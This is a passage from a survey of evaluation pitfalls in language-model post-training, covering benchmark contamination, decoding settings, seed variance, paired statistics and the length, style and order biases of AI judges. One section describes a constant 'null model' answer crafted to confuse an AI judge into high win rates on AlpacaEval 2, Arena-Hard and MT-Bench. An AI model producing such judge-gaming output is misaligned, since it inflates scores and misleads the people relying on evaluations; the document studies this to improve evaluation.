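The evidence that Qwen memorized MATH-500 is strong. RandomCalculation is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gains, because besides being new, it tests long arithmetic, which requires different skills from competition problems, and it used a different kind of reward. AIME 2025 is a closer match, since it has competition problems written after the models' training data ended. In *Spurious Rewards*, training without correct labels changed AIME 2025 scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while random rewards raised AIME 2024 scores by about 10 points.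 This fits the contamination account, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

### Rival explanations and the evidence from 2026

Even if Qwen had already memorized answers or learned useful habits, something in the training must have strengthened them. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With a limit of 20%, a token that started with a probability of 50% stops being pushed up once it reaches 60%. A token that started at 85% never reaches its limit, which would be 102%. Random rewards would otherwise push tokens up and down equally on average, so this difference could leave a net push towards what the model already tends to write.

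Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this account. In their runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved more without it. *Spurious Rewards* had reported no such gain without clipping, but also that those runs varied greatly with the seed. Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that already answer most of the training problems correctly, because fewer wrong answers can be rewarded by accident. They also show that a Llama model improved, as evidence that contamination is not needed. This example cannot rule contamination out, however, because the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both DeepSeek-R1 and the original Llama.

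Several later studies narrowed the possibilities:

- Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After training on spurious rewards, the model found the MATH-500 answers easier to predict but the full text, including the problems, harder. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in the middle layers raised or lowered the effect. But the researchers treated every problem that went from wrong to right as memorized, which partly assumes the conclusion.
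- The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) removed test problems from the training data and then tried random rewards as a check. No benchmark score improved. This is what contamination predicts, but also what one would expect from a model without Qwen's coding habit.
- Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, report that random rewards can help when all the training prompts are mathematical, but do harm on a broad mix. The mathematical set had 100 prompts and the broad one 10,000, so the number of prompts may matter as well.

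*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that contamination is not the only cause. The paper tests checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2 7B's training on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so no checkpoint could have seen these exact problems before. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by only 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

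The effect of random rewards varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. Four of the eight runs accounted for nearly all of that 26.8-point average, and the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points over twelve mid-training checkpoints. A paper that tested one checkpoint with one seed could have reported anything from a large loss to a large gain.

Mao and colleagues also measured the effect of the starting checkpoint with the data held fixed. They collected answers from one checkpoint, assigned them random rewards, and trained two checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The data each checkpoint generates during training therefore cannot account for the whole difference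 in their gains.

Matching checkpoints by starting score does not solve the problem either. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

No study from 2026 settles the question for every model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, calls it open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination is a convincing explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but Mao and colleagues' results show that random rewards can also bring out abilities on new problems. In both cases, the gain depends on what the base model had already learned, so a result from one model family does not show what the method would do for another.

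### Crossing methods with model families

A factorial design runs every method from every starting model. Comparing a new method with two older ones on six model families therefore takes 18 combinations, each run with several seeds. The researchers tune all three methods with the same budget on each family and also report the untrained and SFT scores. For reinforcement learning, *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a run with spurious rewards as a control. The results show the new method's average lead and how much that lead varies across families. The repeated seeds help distinguish a real interaction between method and model from ordinary variation between runs.

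The base models need to come from unrelated families. Four sizes of Qwen 2.5 share much of their pretraining data and possibly the same contamination, so they count as one family. A Llama model trained on another model's answers is not independent of that model either.

The number of families determines how precisely the average lead can be known. Suppose the lead varies from family to family with standard deviation $\tau$, and the families tested are a fair sample of those the claim is about. The 95% confidence interval then extends this far on each side of the average, where $\tau$ is estimated from the same results:

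| Unrelated families | Distance from the average to either end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 τ |
| 3 | 2.5 τ |
| 4 | 1.6 τ |
| 6 | 1.0 τ |
| 8 | 0.8 τ |

Meng and colleagues' comparison shows why two model families are too few. SimPO beat DPO on all four starting models, by an average of 4.1 points on the two Llama-3 models and 5.9 on the two Mistral models. Treating the four models as independent gives an interval of 3.2 to 6.8 points for SimPO's average lead. But they come from only two families, and treating each family as one observation widens the interval to −6 to 16 points. On this calculation, DPO could still be better on the average family.

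Six unrelated families are a reasonable minimum for a general claim. If two methods had an even chance of winning on each family, the same method would win on all six only 3% of the time, compared with 6% for five families and 25% for three. Fewer families may be enough if the lead is large and steady, and more are needed if it varies widely. Two families are enough to disprove a general claim, as happened when random rewards failed on Llama. If the winner changes from family to family, adding more families will make the average more precise but no more useful, and the paper should report which method won on each family.

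Such a study is feasible for models of moderate size. Ten tuning trials for each of three methods on six model families, plus three final runs at each best setting, make 234 training runs. Li carried out about as many, although most used smaller models. Li's 7B runs took about six hours each on one H100 GPU, so the whole design would need roughly 1,400 GPU-hours if it used LoRA and a similar amount of data.

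## Decoding settings, sampling budgets and random variation

Even when two models share a starting checkpoint, training data and tuning budget, the comparison can still be unfair because of how researchers sample and grade their answers. A sampling setting may suit one model better than the other, or one model may score higher by chance. On mathematics benchmarks, either effect can be larger than the gain a paper reports for its method.

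### Five settings that can favour one model

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. The temperature $T$ makes the choice more or less random:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0 always picks the first.

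Changing the temperature can raise a model's score without any training. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from one third to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the model gets 67% right on average. At 0, it always gives its preferred answer, which is correct on 75% of the questions. Tu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Lowering the temperature does the same. In a comparison at a temperature of 1, a gain attributed to training may therefore be one that the model could have achieved without that training, at a lower temperature.

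Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. A top-p of 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and drops the rest. This may help a starting model that often picks odd tokens more than a trained one that rarely does.

The token limit cuts off long answers, usually before the model has given its result. On AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues measured a median answer length of 16,363 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, a version of that model trained further with reinforcement learning. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the original model's answers but fewer than half of DeepScaleR's.

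The number of attempts matters if the score depends on the best or most common answer. A majority vote over 64 attempts often raises the score, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Averaging accuracy over 64 attempts makes the score more precise but doesn't raise it on average.

The grading program has to find the answer in the model's text. In *LongR*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents, and switched on an option in the official script that gives a quarter of a point for each answer the script can't extract. A model that never gave an extractable answer would score 25% under this rule, more than the 20.6% they report for the base version of Qwen3-8B.

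Published scores often differ in several of these ways at once. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared the settings used for AIME 2024 results. Oat-Zero-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B both come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero-7B had one attempt per problem at a temperature of 0 and a limit of 3,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B had 64 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

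### How far scores move without any training

Chandak and colleagues used results from Hochlehnert and colleagues as corrected baselines, under the name *Sober Reasoning*. Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much these choices matter. They tested nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 problems of another competition, AMC 2023. By default, they used a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

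| What changed | Values tried | Largest effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling | 20 seeds | 15 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Hardware | 5 computer clusters | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 2 programs | 4.5 |

The paper describes the seed effect as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, because the standard deviation between independent runs on 30 problems cannot exceed 9.1 points, a limit reached only if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Most of the standard deviations in the paper's AIME 2024 results are between 3 and 8 points. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, most are below 2.

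Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the other rows of the table still contain some noise. With ten runs at each of eleven temperatures, chance alone would put the best average about 6 points above the worst. Across five clusters, chance would produce a gap of about 4 points, so the real effect of hardware is probably smaller than 8 points. Hardware can have some effect because chips round numbers slightly differently, and a single changed token can alter the rest of an answer.

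Using the same prompt for every model can also put one side of the comparison at a disadvantage. Models tuned to follow instructions did worse without their usual chat format, while some base models do better without one.

### The best temperature for each model, or one for all

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise researchers to find the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keep them fixed across tasks. Comparing models this way shows which performs better when each is set up well. Using a single temperature for all models shows how they differ at that temperature, which is useful if a product will run at it. It also leaves researchers less room to choose settings that favour their own method.

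A shared temperature is not neutral, though. Suppose two models score as follows:

| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 40 |
| Trained model | 52 | 56 |

The gain from training is 2 points if both models run at temperature 0.3, 16 if both run at 0.9, and 6 if each runs at its best temperature. The 6-point gain is the most useful for crediting a training method because it excludes what better decoding could have achieved alone. Reporting all four scores, one for each model at each temperature, would let readers calculate the other gains.

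As with other tuning, researchers should choose the temperature on problems kept apart from the test, and try the same temperatures for every model.

### Reinforcement learning gains after re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models on six mathematics benchmarks, with tuned decoding settings and ten runs on each of the small benchmarks. The most informative group all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Tu and colleagues tested many of the same models in their position paper. They averaged 32 attempts per problem and used the same family of prompts and the same grading program throughout. These are the scores on AIME 2024, in percent:

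| Model | Original report | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's published score is 15 to 18 points above the starting model's re-measured score, but it gained 1 point or less in both re-evaluations. DeepScaleR still gained 7 to 8 points in both. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points in one and 0.3 in the other.

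Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of the versions trained with reinforcement learning showed no significant improvement and that only DeepScaleR improved reliably. This seems too harsh on FastCuRL, which gained an average of 4.5 points over the six benchmarks, compared with DeepScaleR's 4.6, although it gained less on AIME 2025. They also compare gains with the spread of single runs, which is much wider than the uncertainty of an average over ten runs. L1-Exact and L1-Max were trained to give shorter answers, so no gain was to be expected from them.

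Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 74.7%. Gains on AIME 2024 often failed to carry over to AIME 2025. The 7B version of Oat-Zero, for example, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 problems and 0.1 on the 2025 problems. SFT gains carried over better, but those SFT models were trained on reasoning from larger models, so the comparison does not show that SFT is the better method on equal data.

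Published scores can be too high or too low. Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores with their own measurements and found that eight were higher and six were lower. The differences, some of which also reflect a change of metric, ranged from 15.8 points too high to 6.4 too low and averaged 2.2 too high. Their results also include Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, a 1.5B model from a much longer run of reinforcement learning, which scored 51.8% on AIME 2024. The weak results elsewhere therefore do not show a general limit of reinforcement learning at this size.

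### More attempted answers, and contamination

Tu and colleagues argue that researchers studying reinforcement learning with checkable answers often credit a better model for gains that come from unequal sampling budgets, a greater tendency to answer, or contamination.

A model's willingness to answer matters on factual questions, where it can decline. The table compares two pairs of models, and each pair was tested on a different set of questions.

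| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on questions all models in the group attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| Reinforcement-learned 32B model | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The trained Qwen model answered almost everything but was no more accurate on the shared questions. DeepSeek-R1 improved on both counts.

Suppose a model attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 right, for an overall accuracy of 10%. After training, it attempts all 1,000, gets the same 100 right and correctly guesses 60 of the new ones. Its accuracy rises to 16%, but its wrong answers rise from 300 to 840. Tu and colleagues therefore want papers to report how many questions each model attempted, its accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The effect can also occur without reinforcement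 learning, since a 32B model trained only to imitate R1's answers left just 76 questions unanswered.

To check for contamination, they repeated Wu and colleagues' test with incomplete problems and got similar results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested Qwen3 base models of several sizes. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, the model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 26.4% correctly and the one with 14 billion answered 58.2%, so contamination may inflate the scores of larger models more. Qwen had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing general factual questions, so a general ability to complete text is unlikely to explain the results.

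Their proposed minimum standard also requires equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, and a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts.

### Why the starting model can catch up

That curve usually plots pass@k, the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts. If researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

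The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

An example adapted from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows why the ranking can change. The starting model has a 10% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. The trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

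| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

Training made the model far more reliable on half the problems and useless on the other half. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs one good answer, but someone who can check many answers automatically, as with formal proofs, would do better with the starting model.

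Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They gave starting models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same prompts, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and up to 16,384 tokens. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find good solutions more often but does not teach them new ones.

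A model with many attempts may hit the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck therefore explains little on that benchmark, but the check covered only a few problems. Tu and colleagues note that trained models often gain more on metrics that also require valid reasoning.

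Other experiments give mixed evidence about how general the pattern is. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that the starting checkpoint affected whether pass@32 rose. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead up to 16 attempts, while a 1.5B model's lead shrank, but 16 attempts may be too few to see a crossover.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report no consistent loss of diversity with up to 10 attempts, but some of their results fit Yue and colleagues' account. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 fell from 9.0 points at one attempt to 0.2 at ten. II-Thought, which has the same starting model, went from 2.5 points ahead to 3.6 behind. The lead of s1.1-7B, which learned by imitating R1's reasoning, grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model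 can add abilities that the starting model lacks.

### Prompts, sampling and training seeds

A fair evaluation still gives a somewhat different score each time. The variation has three main sources:

| Source | What a repeat would change | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The test questions | More prompts |
| Sampling | The same model's answers to the same prompts | More answers per prompt |
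| Training seed | The trained model itself | More training runs |

For one trained model, Wang splits the variance of the score $A$ on a randomly chosen prompt $x$ into the parts due to prompts and sampling:

$$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\text{Var}[A\mid x]\big)$$

Uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from differences in the model's expected score between prompts and from variation in its answers to the same prompt. Re-running a model on the same 30 AIME problems reduces only the uncertainty from varying answers, so even a thousand runs can't determine how the model would do on 30 new problems.

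In *LongR*, a method paper from October 2026, Yu and colleagues ran one trained checkpoint with three decoding seeds and got scores between 35.8% and 37.8%. That 2-point range is wider than the 0.75-point gain they report for one change to their reward, but narrower than their method's 3.4-point lead over training without the new reward. Repeated decoding does not measure variation between training runs, and they do not report repeated training runs, so a second run might have given a larger or smaller lead.

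Changing only the training seed can shift a model's scores more than chance variation in the prompts would. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed had no effect beyond chance, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the usual threshold. On one question-answering benchmark more than 5% did, and on another fewer. A significant difference between two checkpoints therefore does not prove that the methods behind them differ. To show that, researchers need several training runs per method, with seeds that change the training. Most of the seeds in Li's OXRL experiments did not change it.

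Prompt wording and the choice of judge add further variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that standard errors that ignore both were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology.

### The standard error of a paired difference

When two models answer the same prompts, the right quantity to analyse is the difference between their scores on each prompt, $d_i$. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ prompts as

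$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

If each answer either succeeds or fails, only the prompts on which the models disagree are needed. Let A alone succeed on a share $q_A$ of the prompts and B alone on a share $q_B$. For large $n$, the formula becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two methods produce models A and B, and researchers test both on 805 prompts, the number in AlpacaEval 2. A alone succeeds on 15% and B alone on 12%, so A leads by 3 points. The standard error is

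$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 + 0.12 - 0.03^2}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The data are compatible with a substantial lead for A and also with a slight lead for B. If the true difference were 3 points and the models disagreed this often, researchers would need about 2,350 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

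Ignoring the pairing would make the result even less certain. If both models also succeed on the same 40% of the prompts, A scores 55% and B 52%. Treating these scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Pairing helps because the same prompts tend to be easy or hard for different models.

Sampling several answers per prompt can help more than pairing. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 with it. With pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. The researcher must average the answers to each prompt before applying the formula, or treat them as one cluster, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Counting them as separate prompts would make the standard error too small. Related questions,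 such as the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation, need the same treatment. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

None of this includes the training seed. If scores also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each method had one run, the standard error in the 805-prompt example becomes

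$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The interval widens to between −1.5 and 7.5 points.

### Testing many methods

A table that compares many methods needs a correction like the one Li used. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false winner in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, cut this to 4%.

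Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. Suppose a paper tests a new method against five older ones:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Both |
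| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Holm only |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | Neither |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | Neither |

Without a correction, the paper would report four wins. The count $m$ must include every comparison the researchers made, even those they leave out of the paper. The 3-point lead on 805 prompts has a p-value of about 0.10, so it wouldn't be significant even if it were the only test.

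Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was no longer significant under a different but equally defensible statistical model, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

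## Biases of AI judges and how they are corrected

More prompts and more training seeds reduce random error, but they don't reduce a judge's bias, which pushes scores the same way every time. Using the same judge for every model doesn't always remove it either. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ for each unit of some feature $z$, such as length. The difference between two methods is then

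$$S_1 - S_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + b\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

The bias cancels if both methods produce equally long answers, because the last term is then zero. Otherwise, the method with longer answers gets credit for length as well as quality. Preference training often makes answers longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, report that DPO lengthened the average answer of the 7B version of Tulu 2 from 204 words to 283.

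### How much judges favour length

Dubois and colleagues showed that a different prompt can change a model's score on AlpacaEval 2 without any training. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers and for answers with as much detail as possible, then compared both with its ordinary answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

Some of that 41-point range may reflect real differences in quality, because a detailed answer can contain more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from information by padding some answers without adding facts and cutting others short. All five judges tested could recognize the more complete answer, and the Claude judge slightly preferred the unpadded version.

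The size of the length bias depends on the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured it relative to people's preference for longer answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured length by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured it by 1.9 points less. When people called two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one in 68.7% of cases.

### Length control, step by step

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues model the judge's verdict on prompt $x$ with a logistic regression:

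$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{L_m - L_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The subscripts stand for the tested model $m$ and the fixed opponent $b$. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. $\gamma_x$ describes the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ coefficients describe how much that difficulty affects each model. The calculation has three steps:

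1. Fit a regression to all the models on the leaderboard to estimate $\gamma_x$ for each of the 805 prompts.
2. Keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of winning on each prompt, and average the results.

In a made-up example with two prompts, let the model term be −0.4 and φ be 0.8. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's on the first prompt and two on the second.

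| | Model term | Length term | Prompt term | Chance of winning | Chance with the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −0.40 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Prompt 2 | −0.40 | 0.77 | −0.50 | 46.8% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | | 56.9% | 40.7% |

Before the correction the model beats its opponent, and afterwards it loses.

On real models, the correction cut the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers from 41.4 points to 9.7. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. A bootstrap test of that increase gave p = 0.07, so chance could explain some of it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may also respond to surface features.

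The correction especially matters for preference methods. A Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places on the leaderboard. A 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

### When a longer answer is better

A method may lengthen answers, and longer answers may score higher because the judge is biased toward length or because they contain more information. Correcting for length by setting the length term to zero removes both effects. If a method trains a model to include a step that it used to leave out, the correction can remove part of that real gain.

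Hu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo different prompts and comparing its answers with its ordinary ones. People and a GPT-4 Turbo judge both rated the pairs. These are the win rates, in percent:

| Answers requested | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

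The raw win rate is within about 5 points of people's ratings, while the length-controlled win rate differs from them by 7 to 24 points. This is compatible with the high correlation Dubois and colleagues found. They ranked many different models, whereas Hu and colleagues changed only the prompt to one model, so much of the difference between answers was in their length and detail. People may also overvalue length, in which case matching their ratings would not make the raw win rate fairer.

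Correcting for length bias can also make reward models less accurate. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained a reward model that agreed with people on 62.2% of answer pairs. Two standard methods, which suppress length bias uniformly across prompts, lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. A third method, which learned from the prompt how much length should count, reached 63.2%. Most of the extra errors from uniform suppression came on prompts classed as length-sensitive, where the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%. However, Bu and colleagues assigned that label based on the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so a model biased toward long answers would be expected to do well on those prompts.

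### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues propose changing the opponent's answers instead of correcting the scores afterwards. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, in ranges from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares each tested answer with the reference in the same range. The table shows how many points DPO added to the win rate of three Tulu 2 models:

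| Model size | Ordinary opponent | Matched-length opponent | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% |

DPO therefore still helps at matched length, but the gain is smaller. For the three sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers above, the judge's matched-length win rates were within about 1 point of those from people's ratings of the same pairs.

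This approach assumes no formula for the effect of length. However, answer lengths can still differ by up to 200 words within each range, and the approach can also remove real gains. When DPO makes a model's answers longer, they are compared with longer and probably fuller reference answers, so the model gets less credit for saying more. Hu and colleagues also note that changing the length of a reference answer may change its quality.

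Since no correction can distinguish useful length from padding, a paper introducing a new method should report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length. If the method leads on both win rates, its lead holds whether or not readers think length should be corrected for.

### A constant answer that beats real models

Length control also assumes that the judge's verdicts are valid. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" that answers every instruction with the same irrelevant text, designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing.

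| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Best verified real model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |

The correction raised the null model's score by 9.6 points because its text was short. The attack also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Constant answers containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, so an ordinary training method is unlikely to get such a result by accident.

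A milder weakness of length control is that it can overrate answers that are short because the model did badly. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

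### Formatting and style

Even at equal length, one answer may have a more polished tone or neater formatting. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked Arena-Hard judges to rate models' answers on five qualities as well as overall. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. The pattern was similar for four judges.

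A correlation can't show that style caused the verdicts, since a judge that likes an answer may rate everything about it highly. Feuer and colleagues therefore also altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell:

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

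The changes differed in size because sarcasm affected the whole answer, while the factual error affected only one claim. Still, a 13% loss is small for getting an important fact wrong.

They also measured the effect of DPO on three Llama-3-8B models trained on different SFT datasets. The other two columns come from tests with known answers.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
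| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in every row while world knowledge fell. The judge may have been responding partly to real improvements that these tests don't cover, but a paper that reported only Arena-Hard would not have shown the loss of knowledge.

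Style control applies the idea of length control to formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression can include a term for any other measurable feature, such as the number of lists or headings. Setting those terms to zero gives an estimate for two answers with the same formatting.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length bias by estimating the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracting it from each answer's reward. This raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.1 points, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The paper reports that the method also works for formatting and with GPT-4 as the judge. The method assumes that an answer's true quality doesn't depend on the feature being corrected for, which is false if, for example, a numbered list makes instructions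 easier to follow.

Both methods can remove a judge's preference for features that software can count, but they don't remove its preference for a confident or polite tone unless researchers find a way to measure tone. They also don't make the judge better at spotting factual errors.

### Answer order

AI judges that compare two answers tend to favour the first. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had four judges compare 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, a difference larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. *PRIMEAPE* found this preference in every language and for every quality it tested.

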